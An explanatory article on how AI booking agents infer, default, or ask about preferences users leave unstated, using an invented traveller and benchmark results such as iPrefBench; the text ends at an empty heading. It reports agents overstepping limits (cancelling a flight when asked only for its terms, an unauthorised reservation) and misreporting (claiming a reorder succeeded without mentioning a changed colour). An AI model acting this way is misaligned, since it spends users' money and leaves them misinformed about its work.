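# How AI agents handle preferences their users have not stated: inference, defaults, questions and refusals

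## What a booking agent knows about its user and what it must fill in

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for its user, such as booking a flight or answering email, whereas a chatbot only gives advice or drafts text. An OECD.AI post, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, defines agents as systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them with some autonomy, using tools to reach particular goals. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Their tools can include a web browser, a calendar or a payment card.

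People rarely tell an agent everything it needs to know. Someone who asks for a flight may not mention the seat, luggage or fare type, but the booking form requires a choice for each. The agent can infer each choice from the user's past behavior, keep the form's default, or ask the user.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the aim of software that understands its user and acts for them to Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok's learning interface agents of 1993 and to later work by Henry Lieberman. Maes and Kozierok's agents learned a person's habits by watching them work. The paper also cites Eric Horvitz's 1999 principles for mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the program can take the next step and the program must decide when to act and when to ask.

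### From advice to purchases

Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, uses the example of an email to explain how a chatbot differs from an agent. A chatbot drafts the email and the user decides what to do with it, while an agent finds the relevant information, writes the email and sends it.

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop. At each step $t$, the environment is in some state $s_t$, such as a page of search results or a reply from the user, and the agent has an internal state $h_t$, which holds what it has retrieved and worked out so far. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t)$ selects the next action $a_t$. The action changes the environment, and the loop repeats until the task ends. For a personalised agent, the policy becomes $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, p_u)$, where $p_u$ represents the preferences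 of user $u$, so the same request can produce different bookings for different people. But the agent has only an estimate of $p_u$, built from the data it has collected, and an error in that estimate can lead to the wrong booking.

If a chatbot suggests flying on the wrong day, the user can read the suggestion and ignore it. An agent may type the wrong day into a form several screens before anyone looks, and then go on to pay. The step after which an action costs money or is hard to undo is the *commit point*. A wrong assumption is far harder or more expensive to fix after that point than before it.

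Skift, a travel news outlet, reports that personal agents such as Instinct, Claude and Meta's Muse increasingly book and manage trips for their users. One airline refuses their bookings, as CBS News reports in *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI announced a service that lets its agents pay merchants without seeing the user's card details (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

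Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a user who asks an agent to book a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that drops the checked bags. Every payment is authorised, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman writes that existing card disputes may still offer some remedy, but that they do not clearly establish who bears the loss when the agent's judgment is at fault.

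Some reports describe real cases too, though second-hand. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays a post by a man in Los Angeles who paid a $200 cancellation fee for a restaurant table that Instinct had reserved without his authorisation.

### Ana's request

From here on, the example is an invented traveller, Ana, who writes to her agent, "Book my trip to the Lisbon conference, 12 to 15 March."

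Ana has used the agent before. It stores facts and preferences about her in a *profile*, and it can see her past bookings. The profile lists her home airport and records that she is vegetarian, but the field for her hotel budget is blank. On her last ten flights, she took an aisle seat on the first seven and a window seat on the latest three. She declined travel insurance on her last trip. She once asked for step-free access and declined to say why. Suppose the agent has no other records of how she travels.

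Ana has told the agent some of what it needs to book the trip. These are her *stated preferences*, the things she has said she wants in this request or an earlier one. The dates are in her message. Her diet is in the profile because she once told the agent about it, so it counts as stated even though she did not repeat it.

An *inferred preference* is a value the agent concludes from the user's behaviour, history or circumstances without being told. Xu and colleagues also distinguish stated preferences from inferred ones, calling them explicit and implicit. They note that explicit preferences are often highly informative but sparse, which is why developers rely so heavily on implicit ones.

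A *default* is the value that takes effect when nobody makes a choice. It can come from the website (a booking page that opens with one adult in economy), the developer, the language model's tendencies, or a setting the user once saved. An inference differs from the website's default because it rests on evidence about Ana, while the default would have been the same for anyone who opened the page. Inferences and defaults are easy to confuse because both can fill a field without Ana being told.

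A seat number on a ticket doesn't show how the seat was chosen. Ana might have stated her preference by writing "window, please". The agent might count all ten flights and infer an aisle seat, or give the latest three more weight and infer a window seat. It could also use a default, either by leaving the airline's automatic assignment alone or by following a developer's rule to take the cheapest seat. Or it might ask her. Ning and colleagues describe a similar case with the seats reversed, in which a traveller mostly sat by the window over the years but has consistently chosen the aisle in recent months. They count the recent habit as the right answer, but Ana's latest three flights are weaker evidence than months of consistent choices.

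### What the history cannot supply

A *missing preference* is a choice that the task requires, that depends on the user, and that neither the request nor the profile settles. Ana's seat and her hotel budget are both missing preferences. Her past flights give some evidence about which seat she would want, but nothing in her record indicates her budget for this trip. The budget is therefore *ask-only information*, a missing preference that the agent cannot infer from the history and only the user can supply.

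In iPrefBench, Ning and colleagues test agents on 130 incompletely specified tasks on a simulated iPhone. The agents can consult a log of 3,051 past events and question a simulated user. Each missing detail is labeled either inferable or ask-only. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations identify the restaurant, so asking about it would waste the user's time. The hour and the number of guests are specific to this booking and can't be inferred from the log, so the agent has to ask for them.

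Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven agents tested, completed 91.6% of the operations the tasks required, such as making a reservation. But it got everything right, including the choices that depended on the user, in only 47.7% of tasks. It scored 76.3% on inferable choices and 51.3% on ask-only ones. The tasks contained an average of 0.89 ask-only details, but the agent asked the user only 0.35 questions per task. It could mostly operate the phone, but it lacked knowledge of the user that one more question would often have supplied.

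Ning and colleagues read through failed runs by two of the other agents and found two ways of missing ask-only information. In a *silent default*, the agent leaves a pre-filled value in place without noticing that there is a choice. One agent, asked to book a round trip with no dates given, never treated the dates as the user's to choose, and the dates already in the app went through unchanged. In a *silent guess*, the agent notices that a value is missing and picks one without consulting the user. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its reasoning, then justified a guess instead.

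A guess is silent when the agent doesn't tell the user about it. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that proceed and flag their assumptions from agents that proceed as if their assumptions were established. If Ana's agent chooses a window seat and tells her it based the choice on her last three flights, she can object, but if it only forwards the ticket, she may not find out until she is at the gate.

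The two-way split is neater than real life. Where the evidence for an inferable detail was weak or mixed, the reviewers who prepared iPrefBench edited the simulated history until it supported a clear preference. Ana's history is unedited, and her seat preference is inferable only in the sense that the history contains some evidence about it.

An agent can also look for answers in its environment, as well as in the user's history or by asking the user. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), another test of personalised agents, includes tasks in which neither the agent's memory nor the request contains the necessary context, so the agent has to question the user or explore its environment before it acts. Ana's agent, for example, can look up the conference programme. If the first session starts at 9 a.m. on 12 March, a flight that day will probably be too late, and "12 to 15 March" may be the dates of the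 conference rather than the journey.

### The choices, one by one

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tests agents under an instruction to list the user-specific fields of a task before acting and mark each as resolved or unresolved. Applied to Ana's trip, and with the kind of source added, the exercise gives a list like this:

| Choice | What the agent has to go on | Mark |
|---|---|---|
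| Destination | Her message | Stated |
| Departure airport | Home airport in the profile | Stated |
| Days of travel | "12 to 15 March", plus the programme | Stated, but ask-only if she may need to arrive on the 11th |
| Meal on board | Vegetarian, in the profile | Stated |
| Number of travellers | The words "my trip" | Inferable |
| Seat | Seven aisle seats, then three window seats | Inferable, from conflicting evidence |
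| Travel insurance | She declined it last time | Inferable, weakly |
| Time of day of the flights | Nothing | Ask-only |
| Checked luggage | Nothing | Ask-only |
| Refundable or cheaper fare | Nothing | Ask-only |
| Hotel budget | A blank field | Ask-only |
| Hotel location | The address of the venue | Ask-only |
| Step-free access on this trip | One earlier request | Ask-only |

The marks record only where an answer could come from, so the agent must still decide what to do. Ana's record contains nothing about hotel location, but a hotel near the venue is a sensible default, and most people would prefer it to being asked. Some of the stated entries could also be wrong for this trip. For example, her home airport is the right place to start from unless she is somewhere else on 11 March.

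A profile is more useful if it records why the agent believes each entry. To grade agents, Ning and colleagues wrote a 92-entry profile of their fictional user and linked each entry to the events that support it. With such links, an agent could tell whether the user said she was vegetarian or it had inferred this from her last six restaurant orders being meatless, which would be a poor reason to turn down a conference dinner on her behalf.

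An agent also needs to know why a field is empty. Ana's hotel budget is empty because the subject never came up, while the reason for her step-free request is empty because she declined to give it. The second is a *refusal*, a user's decision not to answer, not to take an option, or not to permit an action. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) separates refusals from other gaps in its method. Its agent has a complete catalogue of what it could know about a user. When it selects unknown fields to ask about, it must leave out known refusals, and it must never guess a value. Ana's agent may still need to know whether she wants step-free access in Lisbon, which it can find out without asking for the reason again.

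### Preference and permission

None of the marks in the table authorises the agent to buy anything. Knowing which outcome Ana would prefer does not give the agent permission to act in her name. Suppose the agent correctly concludes that she now likes window seats, and the airline charges €20 to reserve one. Her preference is a good reason to offer her the seat, but no amount of evidence for it authorises the agent to spend the €20.

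Direct Message News describes an apparent agent error that a user reported on X. The user said they had asked Instinct to look up a flight's cancellation terms, and it cancelled the flight. The user may have been thinking of cancelling, but had asked only for information.

Permission does not imply preference either. Wagman writes that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." If Ana allows up to €200 a night for a hotel, she has not said she wants a €200 hotel.

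ChatGPT Wallet currently requires the user to approve each purchase. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID, and that each approval leaves a record of what the agent was allowed to buy. The approval screen gives Ana a chance to notice a wrong date. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Wagman thinks this will and should happen, arguing that an agent which needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. But once Ana has approved a limit and no longer sees each purchase, everything the agent buys within that limit depends on how well it has understood her. Wagman proposes writing some of the user's priorities into the permission itself, with conditions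 such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me."

Ana has given no such condition, and her message is also vague about what the agent may do. "Book my trip" plainly allows the agent to buy something, most likely flights and a hotel, but she gives no spending limit. Because the hotel budget is blank, the agent knows neither what kind of hotel she would like nor how much of her money it may spend on one.

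## Finding which preferences are missing and which of them matter

Ana's message and profile reveal some of the choices in her trip, and the booking site reveals others. Before her agent fills anything in, it can go through them in three steps:

1. List every choice that depends on Ana, including those the website has pre-filled.
2. Mark where each value would come from, as in the table of Ana's choices.
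3. Rank the choices that are still open by the harm a wrong value would do.

An agent can easily overlook pre-filled choices because no empty box prompts it to stop. A flight search, for example, might open with one adult, economy class and a return date a week after departure. The agent should put all three on the list, even if the pre-filled values turn out to be right.

Few booking forms have a box for other choices, such as how long Ana is willing to travel or whether she would sit in an airport overnight to save money. She gets whatever travel time and layover come with the flight the agent picks. To find these choices, the agent has to compare the available flights and note how they differ.

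Ana could hardly have written all of this down in advance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the goals people give AI systems to contracts, which usually have gaps because a complete contract would be impossible or too costly to write.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a program that searches the literature and writes a report. The researchers often reworded a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first had lacked. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked a limit on scope (such as a period or a place), 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer.

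Three researchers can't tell us what travellers forget, but they could see a result and try again without penalty, which travellers often can't do. Ana might realise that she minds a long layover only when she sees one on her ticket. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for agents that work with a user, includes preferences like this. Direct questions can't bring them out because the user isn't yet aware of them, so the agent has to show the user something relevant first.

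### An unmentioned preference can do worse than chance

Suppose Ana's agent finds two flights to Lisbon, one taking 3 hours for €160 and the other taking 14 hours for €120. If its only instruction is to save money, it takes the 14-hour flight. If Ana values an hour of her time at €10, she saves €40 on the fare but loses €110 worth of time, so she is €70 worse off than on the short flight. An agent that tossed a coin would leave her €35 worse off on average, half the loss she takes when the agent follows its instruction perfectly.

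A more thorough search can make the result worse. If the agent keeps looking and finds a 26-hour journey for €105, it will choose that one, which saves another €15 but takes up another €120 worth of Ana's time.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, $s_1, \dots, s_L$. For Ana, two of them could be money saved and time saved. Her utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute, but so does a cost function $C(s)$. Only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, so she can't have unlimited amounts of everything. The agent's objective includes only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$.

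Their first result is that if the agent's optimisation settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value there. The proof is that if one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly to raise a mentioned attribute. That would increase the agent's objective, so the optimisation would not have settled.

A minimum need not be a disaster, so the second result gives a condition under which the person ends up badly off. For every utility level $u$, the set of possible states with $U(s) \ge u$ must be compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad. Then, for any $u$, however low, fully optimising an incomplete objective drives utility to $u$ or below, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the objective mentions and whatever method the agent uses.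 The condition is also necessary, because without it the guarantee fails for some incomplete objectives.

Flight bookings only partly fit these assumptions. A website lists a finite number of flights, so the loss can't be greater than that from booking the worst one. Some flights are both slow and expensive, and an agent choosing at random could book one, while an agent looking for low fares would avoid it. Some preferences, such as for a window seat over an aisle seat, also aren't about amounts. An agent that ignores seats will usually leave Ana with whichever one the airline assigns, which is close to random.

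The result still helps identify which missing preferences matter. An agent looking for the lowest price will tend to give up whatever makes a trip more expensive, including short journeys, refundable fares, checked luggage and central hotels. Preferences about these are riskier to leave out than preferences that don't affect the price.

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is for the agent to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain for the person. Ana's agent could approximate this by looking for the cheapest flight that is about as long as the ones she usually takes. But the authors point out that it is hard to hold many attributes constant when nobody has listed them.

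Another remedy is for the person to update the objective as the work goes on, and here the choice of attributes matters. The authors define the *sensitivity* of attribute $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is roughly how much the person gains from attribute $i$ per unit of the shared resource it uses up. In Ana's case, the extra €40 for the short flight buys her time worth €110, or €2.75 per euro. Suppose the objective covers the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the agent gives up unmentioned attributes only to improve mentioned ones. Then any small enough change that improves the objective also makes the person better off. The guarantee is local, so the person has to check in again before the changes get large.

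### Ranking the gaps

To rank a gap, the agent can imagine a plausible wrong value and work out what it would cost Ana. With some invented but realistic figures, her list might look like this:

| Open choice | A plausible wrong value | What it could cost her |
|---|---|---|
| Step-free access | A hotel with stairs at the entrance | A room she may be unable to reach |
| Days of travel | Landing at noon on the 12th | The first session, or the price of a new ticket |
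| Hotel budget | €200 a night when she wanted to spend €90 | €330 over three nights |
| Fare type | Nonrefundable, and her plans change | The €160 fare |
| Length of the flight | 14 hours instead of 3 | €70, after the cheaper fare |
| Checked luggage | None, and she brings a suitcase | A fee at the airport |
| Seat | Aisle instead of window | Three hours in a seat she likes less |

The top and bottom rows differ in kind as well as in size. *AcCoRD* separates hard requirements from soft preferences, which the agent can miss and still earn part of the reward. Ana's seat is probably a soft preference. Step-free access may be a hard requirement, in which case no saving elsewhere would make up for getting it wrong.

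The agent often doesn't need an exact value. The two flights are equally good if Ana values her time at about €3.64 an hour (€40 ÷ 11). If she values it more than that, the short flight is better. That is a fairly safe assumption about someone travelling to a conference, so the agent can choose the flight without asking. The hotel budget is different, because sensible guesses range from a hostel to a suite. Whether a gap justifies a question also depends on how likely the agent is to guess wrong and how much trouble the question would cause her.

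### How often agents ask for what they cannot know

The most direct evidence on whether agents find which preferences are missing comes from the iPhone test that Ning and colleagues at Apple and Ohio State University published in October 2026. Of its 130 tasks, 58.5% contain at least one ask-only detail. A language model plays the user, a fictional person named Jordan Avery. The agent starts with no information about Jordan except the event log.

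The authors score the agent's questions with two measures. For task $t$, let $U_t^{\text{ask}}$ be the set of ask-only details, $Q_t$ the agent's requests for information, and $E_t$ the ask-only details that those requests cover. Then

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\sum_t |E_t|}{\sum_t |U_t^{\text{ask}}|}, \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{\sum_t |E_t|}{\sum_t |Q_t|}.$$

Recall is the share of the necessary information that the agent asked for. Precision is the share of its requests that were necessary. A message that asks for three separate values counts as three requests, and a repeated request counts again.

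Suppose Ana's trip had six ask-only details, and her agent asked about her budget, her luggage, her budget again, and whether she was vegetarian. Its recall would be 33%, because it covered two of the six details, and its precision would be 50%, because two of its four questions were useful.

The seven agents scored as follows, in percent:

| Agent | Actions completed | Full success | Inferable choices right | Ask-only choices right | Recall | Precision |
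|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6 | 47.7 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 39.2 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 36.2 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8 | 36.2 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6 | 31.5 | 67.8 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6 | 30.0 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5 | 26.2 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |

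No agent asked for half of the information it needed, and between a quarter and two-fifths of the requests were unnecessary. Nearly all the questions were specific and easy to answer, so wording was not the problem. Kimi K3 got 39.3% of the choices that it could reliably settle only by asking right, but it asked about only 15.9% of them. The two figures use different averages, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that some of its correct choices were lucky guesses.

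These scores don't translate directly into error rates for real bookings. Where possible, the reviewers gave each ask-only detail a value different from the app's pre-filled one, so that an agent couldn't succeed by leaving the defaults unchanged. On a real site, a default such as "one adult" is often correct. The simulated Jordan also answers every question patiently and without effort, which real users may not. Both measures count every detail equally, so forgetting to ask for the travel date lowers recall as much as forgetting a minor detail.

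### Four kinds of error

Ning and colleagues reviewed all the failed runs of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B and sorted the personal mistakes by whether the value was ask-only or inferable and whether the agent had noticed the choice. Of the four resulting types, the silent default and the silent guess involve ask-only values. At least one of the four types appeared in 89% of Sonnet's 79 failures and 84% of Qwen's 96.

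The round trip booked on the app's own dates was a silent default. The agent made a silent guess when the user wanted a ride "with friends" without saying how many. It noticed that the number was missing, assumed a group of at most four, and booked a car with one seat too few for the party of five.

In a *missed inference*, the user's history shows the preference, but the agent doesn't notice that there is a choice to make. A user, Jordan, asked for a table at a nice Japanese restaurant. Jordan sets a seating preference on every reservation, usually the bar at this kind of restaurant. Jordan also wanted a table for three at 7:30. The agent left the seating field at "No Preference", kept the default party of two, took the first free slot, at 7:00, and noted that everything matched the request.

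In a *wrong inference*, the agent notices the choice and consults the history, but draws the wrong conclusion. When Jordan asked it to record "my usual morning workout", the agent found many morning runs in the log and started recording a run, but Jordan had switched to cycling about a month earlier.

A list of choices would help most with silent defaults and missed inferences, because in both the agent never notices the choice. In the other two types, the agent has found the choice but needs to judge it better.

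Agents do better when something visibly goes wrong. In 13 tasks where the user's preferred option was unavailable, they asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual, but they still did not always ask. One agent that was reordering a cream-coloured tumbler bought it in rose quartz instead. It reported that it had reordered the tumbler, but did not mention the colour.

An agent's finished work may not show that a preference was missing. When Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions, the agents' reports met the user's needs less well, but the citations supported the claims about as well as before. Similarly, every line of a flight confirmation can be accurate even if Ana didn't choose the dates.

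Models also differ in whether they state their assumptions. *AgentHabit* profiles 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. Qwen's and Google's models often filled in missing information without asking or stating an assumption, while all but the smaller GPT and Claude models tended to state theirs. In the paper's example, a user who relies on public transport might book accommodation around a travel plan before discovering that the plan assumes a car. Asking a model how it usually behaves is unreliable because the models' self-descriptions matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the traits.

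### Prompting the agent to look for gaps

The standard instructions in iPrefBench already told agents to ask when a detail mattered and the history didn't settle it. Ning and colleagues then added a separate clarification phase before the task began. The agent had to identify the choices the request left open, resolve what it could from the log, and write one short question for each remaining choice. This phase resembles the first two steps of the procedure above.

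Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0%, and the share of ask-only choices it got right rose from 41.5% to 82.0%. It fully succeeded in 53.8% of tasks, up from 39.2%, a higher rate than the stronger Opus 5 achieved without the extra phase. But its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, so more than half of its requests were unnecessary. Qwen3.8-27B's recall also rose, from 21.2% to 69.0%, while its precision fell from 70.6% to 60.9%.

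That may be a good trade for a flight. Sonnet went from about one question every four tasks to 1.37 per task, and one extra question is a small burden if it gets the dates right. It would be more annoying for a user who gives the agent twenty small errands a day. The prompt included an instruction to ask only about details that "genuinely matter", but no method for deciding which ones do, so the experiment doesn't test whether ranking the gaps by harm would recover some of the lost precision.

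More history did not solve the problem. The agents were tested with none of the log, with a selection of relevant events, and with the whole log. With the 50 most relevant events, Qwen3.8-27B's score on inferable choices rose from 35% to 63%, and the full log did not raise it further. As the agents saw more history, they asked fewer unnecessary questions, but their ask-only scores barely changed, and Qwen's recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. A longer record of Ana's flights would help her agent choose a seat but not recognize that her budget for this trip is unknown, and it might make the agent more willing to guess.

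### Missing and ambiguous instructions

Ana's hotel budget is missing, while her dates, "12 to 15 March", are ambiguous. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this distinction matters in *AM-BENCH*. They wrote complete instructions for 48 tasks, then made six weaker versions of each in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The goal is the result the user wants, the context is the inputs and sources the agent needs, and the constraints are the limits on what the agent may do.

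They ran five models in four harnesses, a harness being the software that manages a model's context and tools. With three runs per setting, this came to 20,160 runs. A run was successful if the agent completed the task and also kept to all the original constraints, including any that the weaker version had left out. The results, in percent, were:

| Instructions | Completed | Kept to constraints | Successful | Agent asked |
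|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did in all three categories, but the difference between goals and constraints was larger. Without a goal, the agents seldom finished, and they asked questions in almost a third of runs. Without the constraints, they finished as often as with complete instructions but never succeeded, and they hardly ever asked questions. This is probably because a missing constraint, unlike a missing goal, doesn't get in the way of the work.

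The agents' questions received no reply, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result for the same model and harness on the complete instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because the agents asked questions in so few of those runs.

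The zero for missing constraints overstates the danger for an ordinary booking. Most of the tasks are office, data or command-line work, though they include finding a restaurant and scheduling a vacation. The constraints cover things like access to protected data. In one published example, the weaker version drops the ban on opening protected files and also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and an agent that follows this instruction fails. Ana forgot to state a budget, but she did not encourage her agent to overspend.

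The direction of the result probably carries over. A hotel website lets an agent book a €200 room for someone who wanted to spend €90. If agents ask mainly when they are stuck, they will tend to miss this kind of missing preference, even though the budget is near the top of Ana's list.

### When the stated preferences settle nothing

Even when a user has stated all her priorities, her agent may not know which option she would choose. Suppose Ana has told her agent what she values in a hotel, in order of importance: near the venue, quiet, breakfast, a gym. One hotel is near the venue and has a gym. Another is quiet and serves breakfast. The first has her top priority and the second has her next two, so the agent can't tell from her ranking which hotel she would prefer.

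Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a ranking of items and asked them to compare two bundles. When neither bundle was better item by item, the correct answer was that the ranking doesn't decide between them. In the main version, with 50 fully ranked items, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b never gave that answer, and GPT-5.2 gave it 17% of the time. The models chose the bundle with the best single item in 83% to 100% of responses, depending on the model. When one bundle was better item by item, all four models were right every time.

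By that rule, Ana gets the hotel near the venue. The models almost always followed it, even when the other bundle contained more than 20 items, but they stated it as an assumption in at most 17% of responses. The authors also replaced the abstract items with dishes and described a person choosing a meal, to test whether everyday language would help. GPT-5.2 still never recognised that the choice was open, and gpt-oss-120b recognised this in 2% of cases.

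All four models are older than the ones in iPrefBench, and they answered single questions with no user to consult, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's booking agents. The rule is also defensible, since many people would choose a hotel by their top priority. But a trade-off like this never shows up as an empty field, which is a problem for Ana. Her agent would have every priority marked as stated, and would have to compare the two hotels to find that a preference was still missing.

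In another task, the models received a set of pairwise comparisons and had to work out whether one item ranked above another. Offering "not enough information to decide" as a possible answer helped some models and harmed others. On the densest sets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from never recognising an unanswerable question to always recognising it, but its accuracy on answerable questions dropped from 100% to 33% because it chose the new option there too. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 100% on the unanswerable questions and lost no accuracy on the others.

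## Inferring a preference from the user's history

Ana's history contains more evidence about her seat preference than about any other open choice on her list. To guess that preference from her ten flights, her agent has to collect the relevant choices, give less weight to any she made when her options were limited, decide how much more the recent ones should count, estimate a probability, and check that this trip resembles the earlier ones.

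### The seat calculation

The probability is easiest to follow if every flight counts equally. Suppose that before the agent saw any of Ana's flights, it considered every long-run share of aisle seats, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. This starting assumption is a *uniform prior*. After $n$ flights with $a$ aisle seats, the probability that she would take the aisle next time is

$$P(\text{aisle}) = \frac{a+1}{n+2}.$$

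If the user chose an aisle seat on seven of ten flights, the estimated probability that they will choose one next is $(7+1)/(10+2) \approx 0.67$, so the agent would book an aisle seat. A single flight in an aisle seat would give the same estimate, $(1+1)/(1+2) \approx 0.67$, so the figure doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

The formula ignores the order of the flights, which matters here. If three window seats fell at random among ten flights, they would land on the latest three only one time in 120. Something has probably changed, so it makes sense to give the recent flights more weight.

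Let each flight count 0.7 times as much as the next newer one. The three window seats then have weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.49, or 2.19 altogether, while the seven aisle seats add up to only 1.05. With these totals in place of the counts,

$$P(\text{aisle}) = \frac{1.05+1}{1.05+2.19+2} \approx 0.39,$$

and the agent would book a window seat. Other weights give other answers:

| Weight relative to the next newer flight | Probability of aisle | Seat to book |
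|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | Aisle |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | Aisle |
| 0.84 | 0.50 | Either |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | Window |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | Window |

So the same ten flights support either seat, depending on a number that somebody has to choose. Choosing it sensibly requires evidence about how quickly seating habits change, and Ana's flights contain only one apparent change, which isn't enough to estimate that.

The other steps can change the answer just as much. Suppose Ana booked the older two of the three recent flights late and got window seats because nothing else was left. Without those two flights, the equal-weight figure rises to 0.80 and the 0.7 rule gives 0.51. Or suppose all three window seats were on overnight flights, where she wanted a wall to sleep against. Those flights would be weak evidence about a three-hour daytime flight to Lisbon, and the remaining seven, counted equally, would give 0.89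 for the aisle. Each correction also leaves the agent with fewer flights to learn from.

### Why a choice is not a preference

Economists call the method behind this calculation *revealed preference*. It infers what people want from what they choose, and dates back to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain someone's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They note that economists nearly always treat the two as the same, and list five factors that make a gap more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times.

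Booking a trip can involve all five. Ana may accept whatever seat the airline assigns, pick one of fifty fares without comparing them, and choose a hotel in a city she doesn't know because the website labels it "popular". She may also book a 6 a.m. departure because the saving is immediate and the early start is weeks away. Other people affect her choices too. Her seat record would look the same if her employer had stopped paying for seat reservations, or if she had started travelling with a tall colleague who needed the aisle.

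Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) name the general difficulty in *The Inversion Problem*. An *inversion problem* arises when the goal involves a mental state, such as a preference, that has to be inferred from data recording only behaviour. Their example is a "smart pantry" that restocks a kitchen by tracking what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags are soon empty and orders bigger ones, then more of them. It predicts very accurately what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. More data of the same kind would improve the pantry's predictions without preventing this overeating.

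An earlier paper by three of the same authors has a mathematical version. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person scrolling through posts on a platform that wants only to make its users happy. After each post, the person still wants more with probability $q$. Separately, with probability $p$, the post is tempting enough that they go on to the next one automatically, whether they want more or not. A post is worth $v$ on average while the person still wants more and nothing afterwards, and it always takes up time worth $W$. For someone who stays as long as they want more, these assumptions imply an expected session length $L$ and net benefit $B$ of

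$$L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad B = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{Wp}{1-p}.$$

In both formulas, the first term comes from posts the person wanted and the second from posts they scrolled through on impulse.

If $v = 1.5$ and $W = 1$, a user with $q = 6/7$ and no impulsive scrolling reads seven posts on average and gains 3.5. A user with $q = 0.8$ and $p = 2/3$ reads the same average number of posts but gains only 0.5. A platform that measures only average session length can't distinguish the two users. If it then makes its posts more tempting and raises $p$ to 3/4, the second user's sessions would average eight posts and lose 0.5. A user who foresees this loss stops visiting, so engagement rises for a while and then collapses.

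People book flights less compulsively than they scroll, and they have more time to think, so Ana's seat choices probably reflect her preferences more closely than scrolling through a social media feed would. Her impulse purchases, such as an upgrade the website offers just before payment, may reflect her preferences less closely than her seat choices do.

Behaviour is still useful evidence. In their 2023 paper, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing behaviours that take different amounts of thought. Clicking on an article, for example, is more automatic than reading it to the end. By the same logic, a seat that Ana paid €20 to reserve is better evidence of her preferences than one she was assigned and accepted. Kleinberg and colleagues also describe how search engines improved their rankings by correcting for people's tendency to click on results near the top of a list, even when better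 ones are further down. An agent could similarly give less weight to Ana's choice of a hotel from the top of a page.

### How well agents recover preferences

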